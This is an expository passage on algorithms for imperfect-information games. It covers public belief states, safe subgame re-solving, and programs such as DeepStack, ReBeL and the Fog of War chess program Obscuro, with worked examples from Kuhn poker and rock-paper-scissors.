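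### What the classical tree leaves out

A classical game tree has information sets only for the player about to move, so it cannot show what all the players have observed together. Kuhn poker has the same classical tree whether the players show their cards at the end or discard them unseen, because nobody acts afterwards. Kovarik and Lisy point out that seeing the cards can matter if the players meet again.

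The two versions of the bet on card A or B have the same classical tree but different public trees. If player 2 sees the card at once, the public tree splits as soon as the referee turns the card over. If player 2's eyes are closed, both cards belong to the same public state until player 2 looks. Therefore, no method can recover the right public tree from the classical tree alone.

In *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013), Burch, Johanson and Bowling attempted to reconstruct each player's information at histories where the player does not act. They extended the player's information sets to these histories using only the information sets the player had already visited and the actions it took there. Kovarik and Lisy compare this kind of model to a game in which players enter the room only for their own turns, hear from a referee what has happened, and leave after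 acting.

In Kuhn poker, this reconstruction merges public states that should be separate. Player 2 has not yet acted at the start of the game or just after the deal, so these two points look the same to it and fall into one public state. After a check and a bet, player 2 has no decisions left, so player 1's fold or call falls into the same public state as the bet. The line of play "deal, check, bet, call" has three public states instead of five.

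Kovařík and colleagues found the same problem in limit Texas hold'em. Along a line of play where both players make only the standard bets, the reconstruction gives five public states instead of the expected twelve. These five do not even match the betting rounds.

Another approach would be to give every player as much information as the classical tree allows, as early as possible. Kovarik and Lisy show that some trees permit several such assignments, with no single most informative one. Morenville and Piette (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty*, consider classical trees unsuitable for programs meant to play any game, partly because no general method can determine from them which information is public and which is private.

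### Branches of the public tree as subgames

An ordinary subgame starts from a single history that the player to move can distinguish from all others. It contains everything that can follow, and it includes either all or none of the histories in each information set. Every position in chess starts a subgame, but Kuhn poker has no subgame smaller than the whole game, because every information set at which a player acts contains two histories. If we treated the part that follows "QJ, check" as a separate game, player 2 would know that player 1 has the Queen.

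Burch and colleagues instead define a subgame so that it can start from several histories. It must contain every history that can follow them. If it contains one history from a player's information set, it must also contain the rest of that set, even if that player is not the one acting. In rock-paper-scissors where player 1 secretly chooses first, the rest of the game starts from three histories, one for each choice. All three must be included because player 2 cannot tell them apart, even though player 1 can.

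A branch of the public tree meets these requirements. It consists of every history whose public state is a given public state or extends it. Play never leaves the branch, because later events only add to the public record. Histories that a player cannot tell apart always have the same public record, so the branch contains all of them or none. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the branch is the same whether one works with histories, any player's information states or public states.

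In Kuhn poker, the branch after a check starts from six histories and contains 30 in total. The branch after a bet also starts from six and contains 18. The remaining seven histories are the root and the six deals. The probability of each starting history depends on earlier play, so solving a branch requires beliefs about the cards in addition to the branch itself.

A game can be divided into subgames without using public information. *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2022) notes that putting everything except the root into one subgame is also valid, though it does not reduce the work, and calls division by public information by far the most natural and common method. If the dealer in Kuhn poker whispers the betting to the players, the public tree no longer separates the branch after a check from the branch after a bet, but a division based on common knowledge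 still does.

### A game with almost no public information

Fog of War chess, also called dark chess, is a severe test of this approach. Each player sees only its own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. If something blocks a pawn, its owner knows the square is occupied but not by what. There is no check or checkmate, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king.

The players see so little in common that very different positions can be connected. Zhang and Sandholm compare two such positions. In the first, White has moved both knights and Black has moved two pawns. In the second, White has moved one knight and one pawn, and Black's queen has already moved to the edge of the board. A computer search found that the shortest chain between these positions has nine links. If the first is the true position, the statement "the second is not the true position" stays true when "everyone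 knows that" is put before it up to eight times, but becomes false with a ninth.

The sets can also be very large. Suppose both sides advance all their pawns until they block each other, then rearrange their other pieces within their own first three rows. Each side has about 2 × 10⁹ possible arrangements, so an information set can contain that many positions. Since neither player sees the other's arrangement, the common-knowledge set contains about 4 × 10¹⁸ positions. The sets are far smaller in actual games because both players try to gain information. In a sample of 1,000 computer games, the average number of positions consistent with a player's record was 17,264.

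In two-player Texas hold'em, the common-knowledge set never contains more than about 1.6 million pairs of hands, so a program can list them all. Most earlier methods for solving part of a game during play start by listing this set, which is impossible in Fog of War chess.

### Searching without the whole common-knowledge set

Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 method limits how far a program follows the chain of links. In the simplest form of the method, the program recomputes its own play only at histories that are possible given its observations, and keeps its earlier strategy everywhere else. In the game with 100 numbers, player 1 would recompute its play only for 50 and 51.

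This can make a strategy worse. Suppose chance draws one of 100 numbers and shows it only to player 1. Both players then choose heads or tails, and player 2 wins one chip if the choices match and loses one if they differ. Player 1's stored strategy chooses heads 52% of the time whatever the number, so player 1 loses at most 0.04 chips per game on average.

When player 1 reconsiders its play for one number and keeps its strategy for the other 99 fixed, always choosing tails on that number brings its overall frequency of heads closer to half. But the same calculation applies to every number, so if player 1 repeats it whenever a number comes up, it always chooses tails, and player 2 can win every game by also choosing tails.

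Zhang and Sandholm prove that one way to avoid this is to add each new solution to the stored strategy but use it only from the next game onwards. In their tests on medium-sized games, the simple method always reduced exploitability even without this precaution. They also used it to build a program for Fog of War chess, which beat an amateur but lost to the highest-rated human player.

Zhang and Sandholm then developed a stronger program, Obscuro. It keeps a list of all positions that are consistent with its record, and chooses a move as follows:

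1. Sample at most a few hundred positions from the list.
2. Build a small game from these positions and the search for the previous move. Keep only positions that the opponent might consider possible, as far as the program can tell.
3. Compute strategies for both sides with a variant of CFR, while adding further moves to the tree. The ordinary chess engine Stockfish evaluates the new positions as if both players could see the whole board.
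4. When time runs out, select a move from at most three of the most probable ones.

The small game includes some positions that the program can rule out from its own information. They still matter because they affect what the opponent will do. In one game, Obscuro, playing White, captured on a defended square with a bishop. Black could not see White's queen, which might have been protecting the bishop, so recapturing would have risked Black's queen. To plan such a bluff, the program has to consider what it would do if its queen were protecting the bishop.

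The 2021 program kept its old strategy in positions of this kind, while Obscuro recalculates it. In a 1,000-game match, Obscuro scored 58.0% against a version that kept the old strategy. The table shows its results against other opponents.

| Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 program | 834 | 33 | 133 |
| Human players rated 1450 to 2006 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| The top-ranked human player | 16 | 0 | 4 |

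The second row excludes 17 games that ended in disconnections, deliberate losses or similar problems. A match between two equally strong players would be at least as one-sided as 16–4 only about 1.2% of the time. Obscuro played its human opponents on a single desktop computer, so its strength does not come from unusual computing power.

Much of Obscuro's strength comes from Stockfish's evaluation function. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced it with a simple count of material and visible squares, the full version scored 81.9% against the weakened one. The weakened version still scored 55.0% against the 2021 program, so the new search also helps.

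Obscuro's method has no general guarantee, since a position it leaves out may affect the best move. It also evaluates positions as if everything were visible, which can bring back strategy fusion at the edge of the search tree.

### Why poker makes some methods look fast

A program can run CFR on the public tree, updating all the information states at a public state together instead of visiting the histories one by one. Kovařík, Milec and colleagues (2021) describe this version in *Revisiting Game Representations* and prove that it produces the same strategies as ordinary CFR.

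The savings in hold'em are large. With all five shared cards on the table, each player has 1,081 possible hands, so one public state contains 2,162 information states, counting both players, but 1,070,190 histories. In Kuhn poker, a public state contains six information states and only six histories, so there is little to save.

At the end of a hand, the basic version still has to compare every pair of hands. A version made for poker avoids this by sorting the hands by strength. This works because a player needs to know how likely the opponent is to have a weaker hand, not the probability of each hand. Kovařík and colleagues compared the versions on the last betting round of a simplified no-limit hold'em game with 61 million histories.

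| Version of CFR | Time for 1,000 rounds | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one history at a time | 5.48 hours | 22 GB |
| On the public tree | 2.89 minutes | 736 MB |
| On the public tree, with sorted hands | 1.42 minutes | 526 MB |

Better programming explains only a small part of the difference, since ordinary CFR also needed about 100 times as many updates to reach the same exploitability.

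Kovařík and colleagues argue that published results are misleading about CFR's speed. Researchers have tested it mostly on hold'em and liar's dice, in which players receive private information at the start and everything they do afterwards is public. Many of their programs use something close to the version for public trees, even when their papers describe ordinary CFR. Someone who implements the published algorithm for a different game may find it far slower than expected.

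Making every action public does not by itself solve the problem. Suppose player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails and player 2 has to guess. We can rewrite the game by first giving player 1 a random secret code that turns heads and tails into X and Y. Player 1 then publicly announces X or Y, but player 2 learns nothing from this without the code. Kovařík and colleagues show that one can rewrite any game in this way, but a long game may need a huge number of codes, and each combination of codes adds to the players' possible private information.

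In games with little public information, such as versions of chess with hidden pieces, they expect both versions of CFR to be too slow unless programmers exploit other features of the game. Obscuro does this by sampling positions and using a chess engine to evaluate them. For each move, it runs its variant of CFR on a tree that averages about 1.1 million histories and 14,404 information sets, a tiny part of the full game.

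## Why a position's value depends on public beliefs

In a game with imperfect information, the same public state can have different values depending on the strategies that led to it. A branch of the public tree starts from several histories, and those strategies affect how likely each history is. A program that solves the branch separately therefore needs the histories' probabilities. A chess program doesn't need this information, because a chess position has the same value however the players reached it.

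### Rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stake is two chips instead of one whenever either player chooses scissors. Player 1 chooses first, in secret. If player 1 chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, player 2's expected payoffs are as follows.

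| Player 2's choice | Expected payoff | If player 1 plays 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | If player 1 plays 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 2s − p | 0 | 1/3 |
| Paper | r − 2s | 0 | −1/3 |
| Scissors | 2p − 2r | 0 | 0 |

If player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, player 2's expected payoff is 0 whatever it does. If player 1 plays uniformly instead, player 2 can expect 1/3 by choosing rock. The public state is the same in both cases, since the players publicly observe only that player 1 has made a choice. Player 2's position therefore has no definite value until player 1's strategy is specified.

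The formulas also show how player 1 should play. Weighted by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the three payoffs add up to zero for every r, p and s. At least one payoff is therefore zero or more, so player 2 can always expect at least 0. Player 1 can hold player 2 to 0 only by making all three payoffs zero, which requires r = p = 2s, so r = 0.4, p = 0.4 and s = 0.2.

A program that looks one move ahead, as in chess, cannot find this strategy. It would replace each of player 1's choices with that choice's equilibrium value. All three values are 0, so every strategy would look equally good. This method fails because, as Brown and colleagues explain, the value of an action can depend on how often the player chooses it. If player 1 chose rock every time, player 2 would answer with paper, and rock would no longer be worth 0.

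### Ranges and public belief states

A player's range at a public state gives each of its possible information states there a weight, equal to the player's own reach under its strategy. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, player 1 opens by betting the Jack one time in three, the King always and the Queen never. After a check, player 1's range is therefore 2/3 for the Jack, 1 for the Queen and 0 for the King. Player 2 has not acted yet, so its range is 1 for every card. Some papers, including *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), scale the weights so that they add up to 1.

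The probability of each deal after the check is chance's probability times the two players' weights, divided by the sum of these products over all deals, which is 5/9.

| Deal | JQ | JK | QJ | QK | KJ | KQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance × both weights | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability after the check | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 0 | 0 |

Player 1's card is therefore the Jack with probability 0.4 and the Queen with probability 0.6. Player 2's card is the Jack with probability 0.3, the Queen with probability 0.2 and the King with probability 0.5. A public belief state is a public state together with such probabilities, given publicly known strategies. It describes the beliefs of a spectator who knows both players' strategies but sees neither hand.

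The two players' cards are not independent. Multiplying the separate probabilities would give a 2/5 × 0.3 = 0.12 chance that both players hold the Jack, but the pack has only one. This dependence also explains why player 2's probabilities are uneven although it has not acted. Player 1's check implies that player 1 does not have the King, so player 2 is more likely to have it. The dependence comes entirely from the deal, which the rules specify, so a program can store the two ranges and combine them with the deal's probabilities to compute the probability of a history.

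In a two-person zero-sum game, every public belief state has exactly one value, the expected payoff when both players play the rest of the game in equilibrium from those starting probabilities. The public belief state above is worth 3/5 of a chip to player 2. In the equilibrium where player 1 always checks, player 2 learns nothing from a check, and the same public state is worth only 1/18 of a chip.

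### A coordinator for a team

Partners who share a payoff face the same difficulty. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, describe a game in which two players win if they choose the same side of a coin, but the second player does not see the first's choice. If the first chooses heads with probability p, the second can win with probability at most the larger of p and 1 − p, so it cannot value its position without knowing p.

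Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) solve this in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* with a fictitious coordinator that sees only public information, like the one in the belief game for forgetful teams. At each step, the coordinator gives every player a rule, called a prescription, that assigns an action to each private history the player might have. Because the coordinator knows the prescriptions, it can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the private histories after each public observation. In the coin game, a coordinator that has told the first player to choose heads knows that heads is worth 1 to the second player.

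For teams, this construction is exact. A coordinator can copy any strategies the partners might use by handing out, at each public state, the part of each strategy that applies there. The partners can also follow any coordinator's plan without a coordinator. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, point out that each player can keep an identical copy of the coordinator. All copies receive the same public observations and so produce the same rules. The expected payoff is the same with or without a coordinator, so the partners' problem becomes that of a single decision-maker, who can find the best plan by working backwards through the public belief states.

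Using the coordinator can also reduce the number of strategy pairs to compare. In a small example from Nayyar and colleagues, two players both see a shared bit, and each also sees a private bit, then chooses between two actions. Each player has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, which makes 256 pairs. Once the shared bit is fixed, each player has only four possible rules for choosing an action from the private bit, so there are 16 pairs for each value of the shared bit and 32 in total.

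As in the belief game, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of private histories. With 52 possible cards and three actions, one player has 3⁵², or about 6 × 10²⁴, possible rules. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues compared learning methods on six tiny team games modelled on Hanabi, with few enough rules to list. A standard learning method applied to the coordinator's problem solved all six games, while five methods in which the players learned individual strategies each solved between one and four.

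### From partners to opponents

Brown and colleagues describe a similar device for opponents. Each of two players receives one of 52 cards, but only a referee sees them. On its turn, a player announces the probabilities of folding, calling and raising for each card it might hold, 156 numbers in all. The referee then draws an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Everyone hears the announcements and sees the actions, so nobody has private information, and 104 probabilities describe what both players believe about the cards.

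The construction has to change in two ways. Each opponent must choose its own rule, because the two have no common goal that a single coordinator could pursue. The rules must also assign probabilities to actions, since an opponent could exploit a rule that always plays the same action with a given card.

A more serious difficulty is that equilibria of the game with announcements need not be equilibria of the original game. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues show this, although Brown and colleagues call the two games strategically identical. In rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes, player 1 announces probabilities of 0.4 for rock, 0.4 for paper and 0.2 for scissors. Player 2 then earns 0 on average with any reply, so "always rock" is part of an equilibrium. In the original game player 1 announces nothing, and could switch to paper and win a chip every time. The announcements preserve the value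 of the game, but the later player's strategy can be as exploitable as any other. Partners do not have this problem, since neither gains by exploiting the other.

### Why correct beliefs are not enough

A program that re-solves a branch during play can make the same mistake. Suppose it has stored an equilibrium of Kuhn poker but deleted player 2's strategy for the branch after a bet. When it solves that branch again from the correct beliefs, calling and folding with the Queen are equally good, so it may return "always fold the Queen".

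This solution is good within the branch, but player 1 can now profitably bet every Jack. Player 1's best-response payoff rises from −1/18 to 1/9. The error is treating player 1's opening strategy as fixed, when player 1 can change it in response to what happens in the branch. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* calls this method by its usual name, unsafe subgame solving.

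*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* introduced a fix in which the program keeps both the beliefs and the opponent's counterfactual value for each information state at the start of the branch. The new strategy must not let any of these values rise. Suppose player 2 still folds the Jack and calls with the King, and let c be the probability that player 2 calls a bet with the Queen.

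| Player 1's card | Counterfactual value of betting | Value in the old equilibrium | Constraint on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | (−1 − 3c)/6 | −1/3 | At least 1/3 |
| Queen | −1/6 | −1/6 | None |
| King | (2 + c)/6 | 7/18 | At most 1/3 |

Together, the constraints for the Jack and the King leave only c = 1/3, the equilibrium strategy.

To impose such constraints in general, the program solves a modified branch called a gadget game:

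1. Chance draws a starting history in proportion to its counterfactual reach for the opponent. This leaves out the opponent's own earlier strategy, so the program does not have to assume one.
2. The opponent sees its information state and either stops, which pays its old value, or continues into the branch.
3. If the opponent continues, both players play the branch as usual.

In the gadget game, the opponent can always get its old values by stopping. The program's old strategy never gives the opponent more than those values, so an equilibrium strategy cannot either. Since no value at the start of the branch goes up, nothing earlier in the tree can become more profitable for the opponent, and the new strategy is no more exploitable in the whole game than the old one. Re-solving with this guarantee is called safe.

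### CFR-D

Burch, Johanson and Bowling also used the idea to solve games too large to fit in a computer's memory. Their algorithm, CFR-D, divides a game into a trunk, which contains the early moves, and the branches below it. In each round, it solves every branch for the trunk's current strategy, uses the resulting counterfactual values to update the trunk, and then discards the branch solutions. During play, it uses the stored averages of those values to re-solve the branch that the game reaches.

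If the split is halfway through a game with S states, the memory needed is proportional to √S rather than S. For two-player limit hold'em, Burch and colleagues put the requirement at less than 16 gigabytes, compared with over 200 terabytes for a complete strategy. However, solving the game this way takes longer. Reducing the error to ε takes work proportional to 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², so halving the error takes sixteen times as much work instead of four.

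Two experiments tested re-solving in Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds. In the first, the second-round strategy from an almost exact equilibrium was discarded and rebuilt. With safe re-solving, exploitability kept falling towards zero as the solver ran longer, while with unsafe re-solving it levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand. The second experiment started from a crude strategy with an exploitability of 0.382. Safe re-solving reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while unsafe re-solving gave 0.39. Against the crude strategy itself, though, the unsafe method won about 0.004 chips per hand more, because its assumptions about that opponent were correct.

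### DeepStack

Two-player no-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Programs before DeepStack mostly solved a much smaller version of the game in advance and translated real situations into it. Moravčík and colleagues cite an earlier test showing that each of four such programs could lose more than three times the big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, four times as much as a player who always folds.

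DeepStack does not store a complete strategy. It re-solves the game each time it has to act, uses the result for that one action and then discards it. Between decisions it keeps only its own range and one counterfactual value for each hand the opponent might hold, and it updates these as play proceeds.

| Event | DeepStack's own range | Opponent's counterfactual values |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack acts | Update by Bayes' rule, using the strategy just computed | Replace with the values computed for that action |
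| Chance deals a public card | Remove hands that contain the card | Replace with the values computed for that card |
| The opponent acts | No change | No change |

DeepStack therefore never has to estimate the opponent's range from its bets.

Early in a hand, a poker solver cannot search to the end, so it has to estimate the values of the positions where its search stops. Those values depend on both players' ranges. A neural network takes the ranges, the public cards and the size of the pot, and returns a value for every hand each player could hold. The solver's strategies change each round, which changes the ranges, so it has to run the network again each time.

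Moravčík and colleagues trained one network on 10 million random situations with four public cards and another on 1 million with three. They prove that, if the network's error is below ε and the solver runs for T rounds, DeepStack's exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants of the game. To play at human speed, however, the program considers only folding, calling and a few sizes of bet, and the proof does not cover this shortcut. It cuts the search to about 10⁷ decision points, which one graphics card can handle in under five seconds. In a study of 44,000 hands, DeepStack beat professional players by a statistically significant margin.

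In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid (2021) traces search guided by estimated values back to Turing's chess algorithm and Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which learned its values from self-play. Until recently, this kind of search was used only in games with perfect information.

### ReBeL

DeepStack's networks learned from random ranges, most of which would never arise in sensible play. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. Their program, ReBeL, learns from the public belief states that come up when it plays against itself. It searches a few moves ahead, adds the values it finds to the training data, moves on to a public belief state at the edge of the search, and repeats this until the game ends. In a simplified form of hold'em, a network trained this way was as exploitable as the strategy from about 125 iterations of CFR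 on the whole game, while a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful.

ReBeL also has a different way of playing safely. Suppose a search in rock-paper-scissors, with stakes doubled when either player chooses scissors, has player 1 play rock with probability 0.4001, paper with 0.3999 and scissors with 0.2. Rock and paper then each earn player 2 an average of a ten-thousandth of a chip, so an unsafe search might have player 2 always play paper, which loses two chips to scissors every time. Constraints on the opponent's values would prevent this, but Brown and colleagues say these constraints complicate the search and weaken play in practice. They also say that every earlier competitive program that searched during play used unsafe search at least in part.

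ReBeL instead picks one round of the solver at random and takes its next beliefs from that round's strategies. The best reply is "always rock" in some rounds and "always paper" or "always scissors" in others. An individual reply may be highly exploitable, but the opponent does not know which round ReBeL has picked, so only the average matters. Brown and colleagues prove that the average is close to an equilibrium if the value network is accurate.

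In no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. It took at most five seconds per decision. In the three larger versions of liar's dice tested, ReBeL's exploitability was between 0.015 and 0.024, whereas CFR on the whole game reached 0.001 or 0.002, so CFR is the better choice when the whole game fits in memory.

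Pluribus, a program for multiplayer poker, lets each player choose among several complete strategies, computed in advance, at the points where its search stops. It uses the resulting payoffs instead of estimating values from beliefs. The search therefore allows for opponents who adapt their later play, but the method depends on the precomputed strategies being strong.

### Student of Games

*Student of Games* (2021) combined self-play learning with DeepStack-style re-solving in one algorithm for games with perfect or imperfect information. The algorithm keeps one player's range and the other's counterfactual values, and re-solves from them at every decision. In chess and Go, each public state contains a single history, so the ranges carry no information and the search resembles ordinary search. The program played both games strongly. It also beat leading programs at no-limit hold'em and at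 Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a mostly hidden fugitive.

### Removing the ties

Re-solving from correct beliefs fails because several replies can be equally good. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues remove these ties by subtracting a small penalty from each player's payoff for departing from a reference strategy, such as choosing every action equally often. Every branch then has a unique equilibrium, and solving the game with announcements gives the same strategies as solving the original game with the same penalty.

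In rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes, the penalty moves player 1's strategy slightly away from 0.4, 0.4, 0.2. Player 2's three choices then have slightly different payoffs, and these differences are just large enough to offset the penalty and make player 2 mix in nearly the right proportions. The resulting exploitability is at most

αT |log ε|,

where α is the size of the penalty, T is the number of moves in the game and ε is the smallest probability in the reference strategy. In an experiment on this game, solving without a penalty left player 2 highly exploitable. When the penalty shrank gradually, exploitability went to zero.

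The paper describes this as simpler than earlier safe methods. In DeepStack, a tiny change in the opponent's stored values can cause a large change in strategy. ReBeL must follow the strategy from one search to the end of the part of the game it searched, and run as many search rounds in play as in training. The paper's experiments covered only very small games, so they do not show that the method plays better in large ones.

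### Re-solving without a table

The most recent work extends safe re-solving to games where a program cannot store a value for every information state. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, start with a neural network that already plays the whole game and, during play, continue training it on the current branch. Instead of building the gadget game, they use a small temporary network to make the opponent's choice between stopping and continuing, and the program learns from sampled games that begin with this choice. In Battleship, a player that used such extra training won over 80% of its games against one that did not.

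In the theory, the payoff for stopping is what the opponent could earn with a best response. Kubicek and colleagues instead use an estimate of what the opponent earns when both players follow the original strategy. This is less cautious, but some earlier programs played better with it.

They also study unsafe re-solving with a penalty of weight η for moving away from a fixed strategy. If that strategy has exploitability ε, and the largest payoff is R, then solving the whole game with the penalty gives an exploitability of at most

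ε + R√(4ε/η).

The bound is loose. With R = 1, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, it allows exploitability to grow to about 0.063. It also does not cover a strategy that is re-solved in one branch and left unchanged elsewhere. Kubicek and colleagues nevertheless expect a strong starting strategy to change little. Ataraxos, a program that plays the board game Stratego at a superhuman level, limits changes more strictly by taking only one learning step at each decision.

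### Beliefs about an unknown opponent

Using a public belief state means assuming that everyone knows both players' strategies, which is hardly ever true in a real game. Brown and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that an opponent could eventually work out a player's strategy from repeated play. That argument justifies planning for an opponent who knows the program's strategy, but it does not give the program any knowledge of the opponent's strategy.

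The naive Kuhn poker player always bets the King and never bets the Jack. When player 2 holds the Queen and faces a bet from this opponent, the equilibrium beliefs still assign the Jack a probability of 1/4. Despite this mistake, player 2's equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game, but it misses the chance to profit from the opponent's habit. Equilibrium beliefs are useful for computing a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but they can be poor predictions of what a particular opponent holds.

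Safe re-solving avoids most of the difficulty, because the program has its own range and needs only values for the opponent. Its guarantee still applies only to two-person zero-sum games. With more players or other payoffs, different equilibria can have different values, and a program that uses values from the wrong one may do badly.

### The cost of listing histories

To compute public beliefs, the program must also know which histories are possible. *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* (Solinas, Rebstock et al., 2023) shows that finding even one possible history can be intractable. In its example, player 1 secretly sets a list of variables to true or false. At every later step, the game publicly announces a random clause that those settings satisfy. Finding a history consistent with the announcements therefore means solving the satisfiability problem, which no method can do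 in polynomial time for every such sequence unless P = NP.

They also prove that a program can list all the histories in polynomial time if and only if the number of histories in a public state grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. Poker with two private cards per player stays manageable as the pack grows, because the number of possible deals is polynomial in the number of cards. If the number of private cards grows too, the number of deals grows exponentially.

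Even a constant limit can be too large in practice. In Oh Hell, a trick-taking game, a public state with a 52-card pack can contain more than 10⁶¹ histories, so Solinas and colleagues sample them. Their method first constructs one deal that fits the play so far, including which players have shown that they have no cards left in a suit. It then repeatedly proposes swapping cards between hands, and accepts or rejects each swap so that, in the long run, every deal appears with its correct probability.

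In a test on a public state with 544,320 histories, 400 samples gave a good estimate of its value after about 8,000 swaps. Solinas and colleagues do not prove how many swaps a larger game would need, and a good estimate of a value does not guarantee a good move. Sampling also does not reduce the number of inputs to ReBeL's network, which takes one for every information state in the public state. Brown and colleagues consider this impractical for games such as reconnaissance chess, where the players have very little public information.

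## Which parts of a private history can be dropped

The number of inputs that ReBeL's network needs grows with each private action and observation. A player with two possible actions and two possible observations at every step can have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 different records after ten steps. A shorter summary would make such games easier to handle, as long as the player can do as well with it as with the full record.

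Some details are safe to drop. The dealer can deal a hold'em player's two private cards in 52 × 51 = 2,652 ways, counting order. The order affects no payoff and gives the player no information about the opponent's hand, so the player can ignore it, which leaves 1,326 hands.

Other details must be remembered even though they look just as useless. Suppose that in Kuhn poker player 1 must exchange its card for the undealt one before the betting starts. If it gives up the Queen and receives the Jack, it knows that player 2 has the King. The Queen no longer affects the payoff, but if player 1 forgets the Queen, it will think player 2 is equally likely to hold the Queen or the King.

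### Two conditions for a safe summary

Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, give a general test. They consider summaries that a player can update step by step, using only the previous summary and the latest entry in its record. Let k be player i's summary, hᵢ its full record, h₋ᵢ the other players' records and x the hidden state of the world. The summary is unilaterally sufficient information if

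P(x, hᵢ, h₋ᵢ | k) = F(hᵢ | k) × Φ(x, h₋ᵢ | k),

where F does not depend on the other players' strategies and Φ does not depend on player i's own. This amounts to two conditions:

- Given the summary, the distribution of the player's own full record does not depend on the others' strategies.
- The summary predicts the hidden state and the others' records as well as the full record does.

A summary that drops the order of two private cards meets both conditions, but one that drops the exchanged Queen fails the second, because the full record predicts player 2's card better than the summary does.

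When both conditions hold, the dropped details are no more useful than a private coin toss. Suppose a player with an Ace and a King bets if the Ace came first and checks if the King came first. The player can instead bet with probability 1/2 without changing anyone else's expected payoff. In general, the player averages its action probabilities over all the full records that fit the summary, weighted by how likely each record is. Tang and colleagues prove that replacing the players' strategies this way, one at a time, turns any Nash equilibrium into one that uses only summaries and has the same payoffs. With more work, they prove the same result for sequential equilibria.

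The conditions also cover some firms whose costs change every month. Suppose each firm's next cost depends only on its current cost, the prices that all firms have publicly set, and random shocks that are independent across firms. Each firm then needs only the public record and its current cost, and can forget its earlier costs. If the same shocks hit several firms, this no longer follows, because a firm's earlier costs may contain information about its rivals.

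A player who keeps only a summary may lack perfect recall, so Kuhn's theorem does not apply to strategies based on summaries. Tang and colleagues therefore work with behavioural strategies throughout. They count a profile of such strategies as an equilibrium only if no player could gain by using their full record instead.

### When all players use summaries

A weaker condition is enough if all the players use summaries. Their summaries are mutually sufficient information if, when the others act only on their summaries, each player's summary predicts that player's next summary and current reward as accurately as the player's full record does. A player may then be able to safely ignore information that everyone else ignores.

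Tang and colleagues prove that there is then at least one Nash equilibrium and at least one sequential equilibrium in which players use only the summaries. Restricting players to the summaries may eliminate other equilibria, along with their payoffs. In one of their examples, Alice either takes a chip from Bob or leaves it. Bob sees what she did and then decides whether she gains or loses another chip. His decision does not affect his own payoff.

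| What Bob does | Alice's payoff if she takes the chip | Alice's payoff if she leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Always rewards her | 2 | 1 |
| Rewards her only if she left the chip | 0 | 1 |

If Bob forgets what Alice did, she takes the chip and he gets −1. This empty summary of his history is mutually sufficient, because her action doesn't affect his remaining payoff. But if he remembers, he can make her leave the chip, which gives him 0, and no equilibrium in which he forgets gives him that payoff. The empty summary fails the first condition for unilateral sufficiency because the probability that his private history includes her taking the chip depends on her strategy.

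The same thing happens in repeated games where players see all past actions. Forgetting everything is mutually sufficient, but players can then no longer threaten to punish or promise to reward each other's actions.

Using only unilaterally sufficient information can still eliminate some equilibrium payoffs under a looser solution concept, such as weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which does not restrict beliefs at information sets that play never reaches. In another example from Tang and colleagues, Bob has a secret type, left or right, with equal probability. He can steal from Alice, which gains him 0.2. Both then simultaneously name left, right or middle. Alice earns 1 if she names middle or Bob's true type, and Bob loses 1 if he names the same thing as she does.

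To deter theft, Alice must name each of the three at least a fifth of the time after a theft, or Bob can name the one she neglects. But she is willing to name left or right only if she is certain that Bob is that type, so no single belief justifies naming both. Suppose she also has a private coin that has nothing to do with Bob. If she believes after heads that his type is left, and after tails that it is right, she can name each of the three often enough to deter him. Dropping the coin from her record is unilaterally sufficient, but it destroys this equilibrium. That is little reason to keep the coin, because the equilibrium depends on absurd beliefs that sequential equilibrium forbids.

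### Replacing the public record with beliefs

The summaries above are fixed functions of the record. Methods based on public belief states instead replace the public record with the beliefs it implies, which depend on the players' strategies. Tang and colleagues show that there may be no equilibrium when players rely on such a summary.

In a version of their example, a fair coin selects a plus or minus sign, which only Alice sees. She keeps the sign or flips it, and Bob pays her 1/6 if she keeps it. Bob sees whether she kept or flipped it and then names a sign. If he names the final sign correctly, he pays Alice two chips for a plus or one chip for a minus. Otherwise, he pays nothing more.

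In equilibrium, Alice keeps a plus with probability 1/3 and a minus with probability 2/3. Whether she keeps or flips, Bob believes that the final sign is plus with probability 1/3, so he loses 2/3 on average whichever sign he names. But he has to name plus with probability 1/6 after she keeps the sign and 1/2 after she flips it, because this difference offsets her bonus for keeping.

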